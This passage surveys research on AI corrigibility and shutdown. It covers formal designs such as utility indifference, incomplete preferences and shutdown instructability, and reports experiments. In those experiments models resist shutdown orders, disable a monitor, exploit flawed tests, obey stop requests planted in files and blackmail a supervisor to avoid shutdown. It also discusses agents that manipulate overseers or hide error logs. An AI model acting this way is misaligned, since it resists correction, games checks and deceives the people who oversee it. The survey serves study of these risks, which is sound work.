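If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the AI should always wait. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the AI should run program A without asking and wait only when it has program B. She can then infer from its waiting that the program is B, so she approves on 1.1 and 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 1.33, but the AI consults her only half as often.

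Keeping information from the AI can also backfire. Garber and colleagues describe a programming assistant that can see whether a user's code has few, some or many bugs, but not whether she is a novice or an expert. The assistant asks her before trying to fix the bugs unless there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. The three cases are equally likely, so it defers in one-third of cases instead of two-thirds, and the expected payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

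More communication doesn't always lead to more deference either. In another of their games, with one suitable choice of probabilities, an AI that cannot send any information always defers. With a choice of two messages it defers only 2% of the time, and with three it always defers again. (With the published payoffs, always deferring is in fact equally good when there are two messages, but raising the smallest gain by half makes bypassing the human strictly better.)

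These examples show what can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open how common such cases are in practice. They assume that the game has one round and that asking carries no penalty. The human also benefits whenever the AI follows the best policy, since she and the AI have the same payoff. Garber and colleagues are concerned because the payoff may not include everything she cares about. If it leaves out her privacy, for example, an AI that bypasses her to increase the payoff also takes away her chance to object.

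### Beliefs that leave room for the truth

Stuart Russell replied to the argument about fully updated deference, in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, that the argument's paperclip AI is certain of something false. This could happen only if its designers had assigned zero probability to everything people might want except paperclips. An AI that starts with weak beliefs and rules nothing out would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it had more to learn.

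Orders can persuade an AI that a person holds a value it first thought very unlikely, provided it didn't rule that value out. Suppose a tutoring system cares about what its teacher wants, and thinks there is a one in a million chance that she values curiosity as well as test scores. It also thinks she is nine times as likely to order it to stop drilling pupils if she values curiosity as if she doesn't. Drilling does as much good if she doesn't value curiosity as it does harm if she does, so the system obeys once it thinks she probably does. After six orders to stop, the odds that she values curiosity are only about one to two. After the seventh they are almost five to one, and the system obeys. If it had started with a probability of zero, no number of orders would have been enough.

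Still, it ignored six correct orders first, and the teacher could give them only after she noticed the loss of curiosity. Broad beliefs about what people want may also fail to cover the mistake the designers make. Carey's faulty AI starts with the right probabilities for θ, but the error in its reward function keeps it from learning the true value from the human's recommendations. To correct such an error from evidence, an AI would have to consider that its reward function or learning code might be wrong. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is computationally intractable.

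Yudkowsky replies to Russell that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour can fit opposite preferences. So even an AI whose prior includes the truth might give it a probability of 10% and a false alternative 90%, find no evidence that could distinguish them, and act mainly on the false one.

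Russell also suggests that a near miss would be good enough. If people got 99.9% of the utility that an AI with the right function would give them, they would probably still be far better off than on their own. This is true, but the 99.9% figure measures the error by its effect on the final outcome, and designers usually see only how well the AI's function agrees with the right one on particular cases. The agent in the railway example rated three of the four states as people did and still chose the collision.

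An AI might also defer because it doubts its own learning. It would have to believe that its conclusion would be worse than people's even after it had considered all the evidence, including their attempts to stop it. Arbital points out that decision-making systems generally expect to do better by acting on all the available evidence. It compares such self-doubt to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Arbital suggests that work on this puzzle might help, but offers no worked-out design.

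### Preferences that change or are still forming

An AI can never finish learning about people whose preferences keep changing. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a teacher's idea of a good lesson changes permanently. A tutoring system that knew her preferences perfectly and then stopped consulting her would have a 59% chance of still being right after five years, and a 35% chance after ten. It therefore has a lasting reason to pay attention to her.

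However, the system could pay attention to her without deferring to her. It could watch for signs that her preferences had changed, then decide for itself. This same option made Arbital's AI avoid shutdown, and the AI would now have a reason to repeat it every year.

The system may also influence the changes it is supposed to detect. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a value-updating agent as "selecting the values that it will come to possess". The danger is that its current values will affect which ones it selects. If the tutoring system aims to satisfy the teacher and can raise test scores more easily than curiosity, it does better when she comes to care mostly about test scores.

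If a preference is still forming, the human may know no more about it than the AI does. The billionaire who wants to give to a good charity has not yet settled what he means by "good", and his choice will help to settle it. An AI that can predict his choice 99% of the time would learn very little by waiting for it. Anyone who thinks the AI should still wait must believe that the choice is the billionaire's to make, however predictable it is.

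### Authority instead of evidence

On one view, an AI should defer to people because they are entitled to decide, and that reason holds however much the AI learns. Similarly, a surgeon may be almost certain that an operation will help a patient and that she will agree to it, but he still has to ask. He learns little from her answer, but it gives him permission to operate.

Designers could try to include this entitlement in the robot's estimate of true utility by counting a loss whenever the robot bypasses the human. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that its action is good, and the human errs 5% of the time. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 20, the expected value is 9.97 for acting and 9.49 for deferring, so a penalty above 0.48 is enough to make the robot defer. But if the gain and loss are a thousand times larger, the penalty must be above 480. A robot with a fixed penalty would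 therefore defer to people when the stakes are low but override them when the stakes are high, which is when they would most want an off switch.

An AI could also leave people's authority formally intact while making sure they never use it. *The Veto Variable* considers an agent whose goal of promoting people's welfare is correctly specified, and which is certain of that goal. Such an agent has no reason to destroy people, but it may have a reason to manipulate those who can veto its plans, because a veto would interrupt the good it expects to do.

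The goal would do little to discourage this manipulation. If the goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, everyone has the same level of welfare, and 100 people out of 8 billion hold the veto, then destroying all the welfare of those 100 would reduce the total by only one part in 80 million, provided nobody else is harmed. This calculation assumes that the agent sees no benefit in oversight. If the agent expected its overseers to correct its mistakes, it would lose that benefit by manipulating them, however large the population was.

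Designers could avoid these trade-offs by making deference a rule that the robot never weighs against anything else. Every time the rule applied to a robot whose beliefs were sound, they would have to accept the loss of 0.48 in the example above, or 480 when the stakes are higher. They would also have to decide who has authority and over what. The toddler in the self-driving car has no authority over the route, and a ministry's authority over a school doesn't obviously include deciding what parents should value.

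Of the three replies, only authority gives the AI a reason to defer that doesn't depend on how much it knows. But authority doesn't solve the information problem. A ministry with the right to stop the tutoring system still can't tell when to do so if it sees only test scores.

### When the AI is right

Losing deference is sometimes harmless. The computer user is better off on average when the AI runs some programs without asking, and she would probably agree to this if someone explained the payoffs. On a larger scale, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI with a perfect rule for learning what people want would do what they want. It still wouldn't let them shut it down or edit the rule, but they would have no good reason to do either.

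When an AI knows as much as the human, people outside the system cannot easily distinguish it from a faulty one, because both continue after an order to stop and treat the order as a mistake. An AI's confidence is not good evidence that it is right, since Carey's faulty AI is as confident as a sound one.

Bypassing a human can also lose much more than it gains. A sound AI that bypasses her gains only by avoiding her mistakes, which was worth 0.48 in the example of the robot that is 99.9% sure. If a faulty AI would lose 50 by bypassing her, letting AIs do so is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1% of them are faulty. People who cannot rule out a fault rate of 1% should therefore want an AI to defer even when it is very probably right, as long as they could recognise the harm in time to stop it.

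If an AI makes no errors in 300 test decisions drawn at random from those it will face, its overseers can be about 95% confident that it errs less than 1% of the time. But the sample has to include cases where a fault would show. In Carey's game, a sound AI that hears the human's recommendation and a faulty one both take the risky action when θ is 0, so 300 tests with θ at 0 would not reveal the fault.

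A person can tell whether an AI was right to bypass her only if she can check the result without relying on the AI's judgement. The computer user finds out within seconds whether her files are gone and whether her computer still works, and she can change the AI's permissions before it runs another program. A teacher may have to wait years to learn whether a tutoring system was right to overrule her about her pupils' curiosity.

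## Corrigible designs that do not depend on learning preferences

Several designs are meant to make an agent willing to stop regardless of what it believes about true utility, so that its willingness does not fade as it learns what people want.

### Compensating an agent for being stopped

The oldest of these designs gives the agent two utility functions, one for normal work and one for shutting down, and the off switch changes which one it uses. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that such an agent may try to control whether anyone presses the switch. Suppose a delivery robot expects a utility of 100 from its normal function if nobody presses the switch, and 20 from its shutdown function if somebody does. It would give up as much as 80 in utility to prevent a press. If the figures were reversed, it would try to get someone to press the switch, perhaps by alarming its programmers.

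Stuart Armstrong proposed giving the robot a compensating bonus when someone presses the switch, equal to the difference between the best it could expect from each function. In this example the bonus is 80, so the robot expects 100 either way and has no reason to influence the switch. Calculating the bonus requires the robot's own expectations, but no information about what people want.

The bonus also removes the robot's reason to keep the switch working. Suppose maintaining the shutdown mechanism lowers the robot's utility by 1, and with a broken mechanism the robot could score only −500 on its shutdown function. The bonus would then rise from 80 to 600, so the robot would again expect 100. It therefore does better by 1 if it neglects the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who found this flaw, conclude that the robot will act as if only its normal function mattered. If it can rewrite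 its own code, it will not keep its shutdown function. For the same reason, it may build helpers that ignore the switch.

Another version has the agent plan as if the switch had a fixed chance of being pressed, say 25%, whatever the agent does. Arbital points out that such an agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the switch if the ticket loses. The switch then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent values the ticket as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

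Jessica Taylor's version, causal indifference, avoids this by having the agent treat the button press as set from outside, unconnected to its own conduct or to the lottery. The agent plans for both a press and no press, so it has a reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working and to build helpers that obey it. The remaining worry, raised on Arbital, is that an agent that ignores real connections between the press and other events may misjudge the world it is in.

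Both kinds of indifference can still leave the human unable to use the switch well. In an example from *Human Control*, an AI gains a little reward by manipulating its operator, who wants it to stop half the time. The manipulation sometimes keeps her from asking when she should, and she loses 4 units of utility each time that happens. An indifferent AI manipulates her for the small reward, without aiming to change her request, and her expected utility is −0.25, compared with 0 if it had shut down immediately. Indifference removes one motive for influencing her decision, but it gives the AI no reason to protect her judgement or to tell her anything.

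Some simple agents that learn by trial and error need no compensation. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong found that one common method, Q-learning, does not teach an agent to avoid interruptions. It values each situation by the best next step available there, so an interruption does not make the situation look worse. Another method, SARSA, uses the next step actually taken, so it may teach an agent to avoid places where people interrupted it, though a small change corrects this. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the agents cannot reason about themselves or alter their own code.

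### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Thornley asks what preferences an agent would need in order to leave a shutdown button alone. In what he calls shutdown-influencing states, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. An agent that expects to discover 8 facts if it keeps running and 3 if it stops would average 5.5 facts by leaving the button alone, 7.5 by trying to prevent a press and 3.5 by trying to cause one.

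Thornley proves that an agent need not calculate averages to behave in this way. It will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause one if it prefers to stop, provided that it meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not mind, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.
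- It does not care how probability is divided between outcomes that it regards as equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It favours a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

An agent could meet all six conditions and still leave the button alone if it had no preference between stopping and continuing, but a further theorem shows that this can rarely happen. Suppose an agent may discover between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose also that its preferences are complete, meaning that it regards any two options as exactly equal when it prefers neither. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. For example, if a short run with 3 facts is exactly as good as a long run with 2, then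 a long run with 3 must be better than both.

Designers cannot rely on the effort of tampering to deter the agent. Thornley also proves that any agent willing to accept a loss now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, accept a loss now to control the shutdown button later. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept.

He proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, which makes their preferences incomplete. Such an agent prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, but it does not rank a short run with 3 facts as better than, worse than or exactly equal to either of them. People have similar gaps in their preferences. Alice had one between a quiet hotel and a central one, and a small discount on one of them might not have helped her choose. An agent with this kind of gap has no reason to use resources to make its run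 longer.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button gives an agent more time. The training reward encouraged the agents to choose at random between the available run lengths, and to collect as many coins as possible within the length they chose. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

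Thorstad objects to the reward that such an agent gives up. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100. An agent that chooses evenly between them collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent presses the button for the long run every time and collects 100. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives the first agent the maximum score because it does as well as possible for each length, but they acknowledge that this is not usefulness in the everyday sense. The number of coins lost grows without limit as the long run yields more. With two lengths the agent still collects at least half of the coins it could have, but with ten it might collect only a tenth.

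The agent may also fail to accept shutdown. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, when an agent that plans separately for each possible run length plans for a long run, it assumes it will survive a shutdown order, even if the chance of that is tiny. The proposal addresses only the incentive to resist shutdown. A tutoring system with these preferences would not try to extend its run, but it would drill pupils just as hard while it ran.

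### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to make an agent accept shutdown, or a change of goal, without this loss of performance. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target. On the way it must cross a tile that sends a shutdown signal half the time. It can disable the signal by taking a detour, which reduces its reward by 1.

The designers first give the robot the ability to refuse shutdown at no cost, which makes the detour pointless. They then reward the robot for each action as soon as it chooses it. The reward is the robot's own prediction of what the action would achieve if it refused shutdown, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

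| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the signal first and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal first and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go straight to the target and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

The robot's best policy is now to go straight to the target and stop if it receives the signal. It already has its reward by then, and later rewards don't affect its choice, so it loses nothing by stopping.

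The paper proves that this works for any goal that does not value its own preservation. Until someone sends an order, the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal, provided the rest of the world responds to what the agent does and not to its hidden goals. However, the reward does not discourage the agent from blocking orders when it loses nothing by doing so, so designers have to make sure that disabling the switch involves at least a small loss. To prevent the agent from creating successors that resist orders, designers also need to know which actions would create them, and the paper assumes that they do. Because the agent plans as if nobody will ever stop it, it has no reason to keep its work in a state where stopping is safe.

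The paper also tested the idea on three language models by describing the changed goal in a prompt. The models were given programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases, and the changed goal reduced this to 1%. But they still exploited the tests in 92% of cases. The monitor caught almost all of these attempts because its designers knew what to look for. The method can make any goal corrigible, including a bad proxy, and whether the agent keeps people informed depends on the goal its designers start with.

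### Control that includes what the human knows

*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, makes the human's ability to use the switch part of the definition of control. Their example is a future chatbot that aims to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that a user never thinks of leaving, or open a new window after she closes the old one. In their model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to ask for shutdown, and the agent responds. It then either shuts down, along with any helpers it has created, or does not. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

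- Obedience: if the human asks for shutdown, the agent and its helpers always shut down, even in situations where she would not normally ask.
- Vigilance: the agent's conduct ensures that she asks for shutdown whenever stopping has a higher expected utility than continuing, given the information she has. She may also ask when there is no need.
- Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least 0.

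An agent that meets all three conditions gives the human a non-negative expected utility. Whenever continuing is worse than stopping on the information she has, she asks the agent to stop, and it does. The result is therefore at least as good on average as stopping every time, which caution ensures is worth at least 0.

Caution prevents an agent from escaping shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a school dismisses its teachers on the advice of a tutoring system, so that stopping the system would now lower true utility by 8, while continuing lowers it by 5. A vigilant ministry would let the system continue, and the system would never have to disobey an order.

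The information problem arises from the vigilance condition. An honest and obedient tutoring system still fails to be shutdown instructable if ministry officials don't ask it to stop when they should, whether because they are tired, overworked or looking at the wrong figures. Carey and Everitt describe control as a joint property of an agent and a particular human, so the same system could be under control in one school and out of control in another. *Corrigibility Transformation* summarises the requirement as the agent keeping the human informed enough to ask for shutdown when it is beneficial.

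How much the human needs to know depends on what the agent does. Suppose a teaching system raises test scores either by good teaching, which raises true utility by 4, or by drilling, which lowers it by 6. If half of all rises come from drilling, a rise in scores changes true utility by −1 on average. A vigilant ministry that sees only the scores must therefore stop the system whenever they go up, and gains nothing. If the system let officials see its lessons, they could stop only the drilling, for an average gain of 2. As Carey and Everitt note, more information allows a human to be vigilant with fewer requests for shutdown.

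But the condition requires less information than it may seem to. If only 30% of rises come from drilling, a rise is worth +1 on average, and a ministry that sees only scores counts as vigilant even if it never stops the system. Showing officials the lessons would increase the average gain from 1 to 2.8, but the definition does not require the system to show them. Vigilance is judged on the information the human already has, so it protects her from being worse off on average but does not ensure that she can recognise each case of harm.

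The definition also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might let it continue because she is better off overall. Carey and Everitt point out that their definition concerns what an agent does, while the original account of corrigibility also covers what it attempts. Conduct is easier to test because testing it doesn't require looking inside the agent for its intentions.

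### Why obedience matters when the agent is right

An agent might instead stop at the right times without waiting for an order. This property, which Carey and Everitt call "shutdown alignment", requires less supervision. One chatbot in their model manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It works out her real wishes and stops exactly when it should. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, her utility would be −1 with this chatbot running and 0 if she shut it down.

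Carey and Everitt prove a general version of this point. They consider every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves her as vigilant as before. An agent does at least as well as shutdown under all these changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This is a reason to want an agent to obey people even when it knows their present values perfectly, because its obedience leaves them free to change their minds.

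The result requires that vigilance never lapse, because even one lapse could be disastrous under some possible set of values. But for one particular true utility function, the loss from an occasional lapse is only the harm it lets through.

Building such an agent is much harder than defining one. Carey and Everitt prove that both kinds of indifference can produce shutdown instructable agents, though the compensating term does so only in a weaker sense that covers the orders a human would actually give. But the proofs assume that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant, and the example of the manipulated operator shows that it may not.

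Carey and Everitt's own algorithm lets an agent maximise any reward, subject to the constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. It succeeds by definition if any policy meets all three. However, vigilance and caution both refer to the true utility of stopping, so an agent cannot apply them directly without knowing the true utility function. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who had this function could tell an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions.

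Carey and Everitt suggest several partial substitutes. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or designers could train the agent to describe the consequences of its plans. If a tutoring system reported that its pupils would spend five hours a day on old exam papers and read no stories, a ministry could object without measuring curiosity. Designers could also make the agent more cautious by penalising large or irreversible effects, which does not require a full account of what people value. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short of constant vigilance, and leave open whether any comes close enough to be safe.

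Obedience does not depend on human values, but someone has to define what counts as shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve nothing if the system had already passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest that a system should end its influence on the world and hand control back responsibly.

### Putting obedience first

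Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds obedience into the agent and assumes that the human is vigilant. His agent has five objectives in a fixed order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

Weights maintain this order. Suppose the weights are 2,000, 1,200, 1,100, 1,000 and 1, the task is worth between −10 and 10, and scores on the other objectives stay between −1 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the score on the first objective from 1 to −1, which loses 4,000 points. The agent could gain at most 3,220 points from honesty, fewer side effects and the task together.

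Nayebi proves that an agent with exactly these objectives always waits for approval in a one-round off-switch game, even if it and the human see different facts. Garber and colleagues' AI did best by running one of its programs without asking. Nayebi's agent would ask, and could truthfully tell the user which program it had. Telling the user this can avoid the loss from deferring, but people have to answer a request before every action.

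In practice, designers would have to train models to measure honesty, side effects and the rest. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors in these measures and in the agent's planning. But a useful guarantee requires very small errors. Suppose the weights are those above, the smallest side effect that matters scores −0.1, and errors in the four safety measures can add up. Even with perfect planning, guaranteeing that the chance of a violation stays below 1% then requires each measure to be accurate to within about 0.00003 in every possible situation. The agent may do much better than this worst case, but the proof does not show that it will.

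Nayebi acknowledges that learning accurate measures is still the hard part, and calls this a standard machine-learning problem. But even if honesty takes priority over the task, an agent that optimises a learned measure of honesty will tend to find statements that the measure wrongly rates as honest, just as language models found answers that reward models scored too highly.

A perfect measure of honesty would do little to solve the information problem, because the objective penalises false statements but does not reward informative ones. An agent that says nothing therefore gets the maximum honesty score. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. His guarantee of benefit assumes a vigilant overseer and a safe shutdown. His result for many rounds also requires the worst safe round to be worth at least as much as the best possible round,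 which hardly any real task could satisfy.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal, so that it aims only to keep its overseers able to correct it. If the agent also aimed to cure diseases, it would have a reason to resist corrections that got in the way. Without that competing goal, it would work on cures because its overseers asked it to. Harms also hopes that an only roughly corrigible agent would help people find and fix its remaining faults.

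This proposal addresses the information problem more directly than a rule against lying does, because an agent that wants people to be able to correct it has a reason to tell them what their figures leave out. However, it can do so only if it realises that they would care. The proposal gives training a goal but does not guarantee that training would produce such an agent. Since the agent has no other values, its safety depends on whoever gives the orders.

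### What resistance requires and what preventing it costs

MIRI has long argued that corrigibility conflicts with capable goal pursuit, and these designs respond to that view. According to Arbital, if programmers add a shutdown function to an agent that still pursues its old goal and can edit its own code, the agent has an incentive to remove the function, for the same reason that the coffee robot would disable its switch. The better the agent is at finding ways to achieve its goal, the more likely it is to find this one. On this view, making a capable agent corrigible requires changing its goals, not just adding a shutdown function.

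Thorstad argues that this argument needs further premises before it supports fears of an existential catastrophe. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but the agent may have others, such as respect for human wishes, that favour stopping. A catastrophe would also make many goals harder to achieve. For example, an agent that wants to bring people coffee cannot do so if there are no people left.

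Thorstad makes a similar objection to Thornley's theorem, which concerns an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. An urgent request might also change an agent's preferences, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the agent cares about disobeying it. In the second case, the agent would no longer meet the condition that it does not mind tampering with the button.

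Thornley doubts that designers could rely on an aversion to tampering, because tampering is a complicated concept and nobody can yet predict AI systems well enough to be confident that training has made the aversion general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which Thornley has not shown.

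Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give another formal argument, in which they assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have any reward function that fits its training. Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or settle in one of nine other states. For each reward function that favours shutdown, there are nine more that differ only in giving shutdown's reward to one of the other states. If the agent cares enough about the future, none of these nine favours shutdown, so the chance that it chooses to shut down is at most one in ten. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalise from experience. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training never included albino snakes.

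Thorstad's objections show that resistance does not follow from goal pursuit alone, but they do not show that a capable agent would accept shutdown. They are also weaker for harms other than the catastrophes he has in mind. For example, if a system pursues test scores, its goal gives it no reason to stop when pupils lose curiosity, because that loss does not hinder it. Arbital's argument applies to fewer agents than its conclusion suggests, because it assumes an agent that represents its goal explicitly and can rewrite itself.

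The disagreement affects how much performance people should give up for an agent that can be stopped, a loss that Thorstad calls a "safety tax". Suppose a system produces benefits of 100 a year, and a corrigible design would reduce them to 90. Each year there is a 1% chance that the system begins to do harm that will total 5,000 unless someone stops it. If its overseers would notice the harm in time in 80% of cases, and the system would resist half of their orders without the corrigible design, the design prevents an average of 20 in harm a year, more than the 10 lost in benefits. If the system would resist only one order in ten, as Thorstad's argument might lead people to expect, the design prevents just 4, which is less than the loss. The same is true if the system would resist half of all orders but the overseers would notice the harm in time in only 20% of cases, because the design then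 prevents 5.

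## What overseers of present AI systems can see and stop

Researchers have used fairly simple tests to measure how often language models resist an order to stop. Testing how often overseers notice harm in time is harder, because the experimenter has to know about harm that the overseer misses. Some of the best evidence on this question comes from an accident in July 2026.

### Orders that interrupt a task

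Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test of resistance to shutdown. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the models received a message saying that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

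OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad doubts that these results tell us much about catastrophes, because they come from a single study of a single task, in which the models were solving maths problems and could do no significant harm. He adds that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, but this is true only of runs in which the user mentioned shutdown. When the user didn't mention it, three of the thirteen resisted almost every time, and users can't be relied on to mention shutdown in advance.

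The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the inner workings of models, looked for the cause. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and their team describe how they rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
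|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, so keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown order coming only after the answers are in | 100% |

The DeepMind team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if the model tried to save its answers first, so the 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. A thousand runs without a failure suggest a true rate below about 0.3%, but only for that wording and task. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them, and the team does not claim that its own wording would work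 elsewhere.

These results count against the idea that the models were trying to survive. Models trying to survive should have resisted more when threatened with replacement, and should also have resisted after finishing the problems. Gemini's behaviour suggests confusion instead. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite an advance warning, its written reasoning contained doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Palisade's researchers agree that a push to complete the task explains most of the behaviour.

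People still disagree about how reassuring this is. One reader of the DeepMind study replied that the argument about the coffee robot predicts exactly this behaviour, avoiding shutdown to finish a task. On this view, a clear order outweighs the model's reason to resist but does not remove it, and designers cannot write an order against every harmful step that might help with some task. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a narrow motive is enough to explain the results, because the model had a task and shutdown would have kept it from finishing. He thinks the experiment provides no evidence of a general tendency to protect itself in any situation.

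The narrow motive is enough to cause trouble for overseers. They usually want to stop an agent during a task, because that is when it does harm. A stop order that works only after the task is over, or only when worded a certain way, would fail when they most needed it.

### Orders that an agent can check

An agent may also ignore an order because it is unsure where the order came from. Coding agents read files and web pages written by strangers, and any of these could contain the words "stop now". *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) separates this doubt from unwillingness to stop.

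Biyani and colleagues cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check, which confirms whether the request comes from the trusted operator. The six requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a notice that the task had used 95% of its budget. The researchers tested seven models on 150 recordings, inserting each request at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two-thirds of the recordings came from software benchmarks, and the rest from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents.

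With the signature check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on the benchmarks without the check, and planted 32 false requests in files and query results that each model read as part of its task. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks:

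| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

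Much of the apparent resistance in the third column may be caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify, but on this benchmark it ignored none that it could check. A low rate of resistance is a poor target by itself, because a system that obeys false requests can also achieve it. Gemini obeyed almost every genuine request but also most of the false ones, so anyone able to place a file where Gemini would read it could halt its work.

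Doubt about whether the request was genuine does not explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, about 61% came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, about half of the failures came with no explanation, and the model usually just issued its next command. An overseer who looked only for refusals would miss most of these failures. Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives do not establish its motive.

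Small failure rates matter when many agents run at once. If an operator ordered 1,200 agents to stop, a failure rate of 0.3% would leave three or four running, and a rate of 11.7% would leave about 140. Operators therefore need a way to stop agents without their cooperation, such as cutting off the computers they run on. ShutdownMod does not test such methods, because it records only the model's reply to a request.

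A test of whether a model complies with a shutdown request also doesn't test whether the model would prevent the request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score. In an experiment by Anthropic that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a test of compliance can miss manipulation of the kind that Soares and colleagues rule out, though one staged scenario can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

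Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored 0.95 and 0.98 on average, and those from SWE-chat scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use. It is therefore harder to attribute the SWE-chat results to models behaving well because they recognised a test, although the tested models may detect clues that the judges miss.

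### What a rater can see

Language models learn much of their behaviour from people's ratings, usually through a reward model. A rater can reward only what she sees or infers from it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies the consequences. In one of its examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works 60% of the time and that a success is worth 10 to the user. If it fails and the log shows the error, the user fixes the problem herself, and the result is worth 0. The agent can also hide error messages, so that the log looks clean even when the installation fails. The user then discovers the failure at a bad moment, and the result is worth −5. Hiding errors lowers average true utility from 6 to 4.

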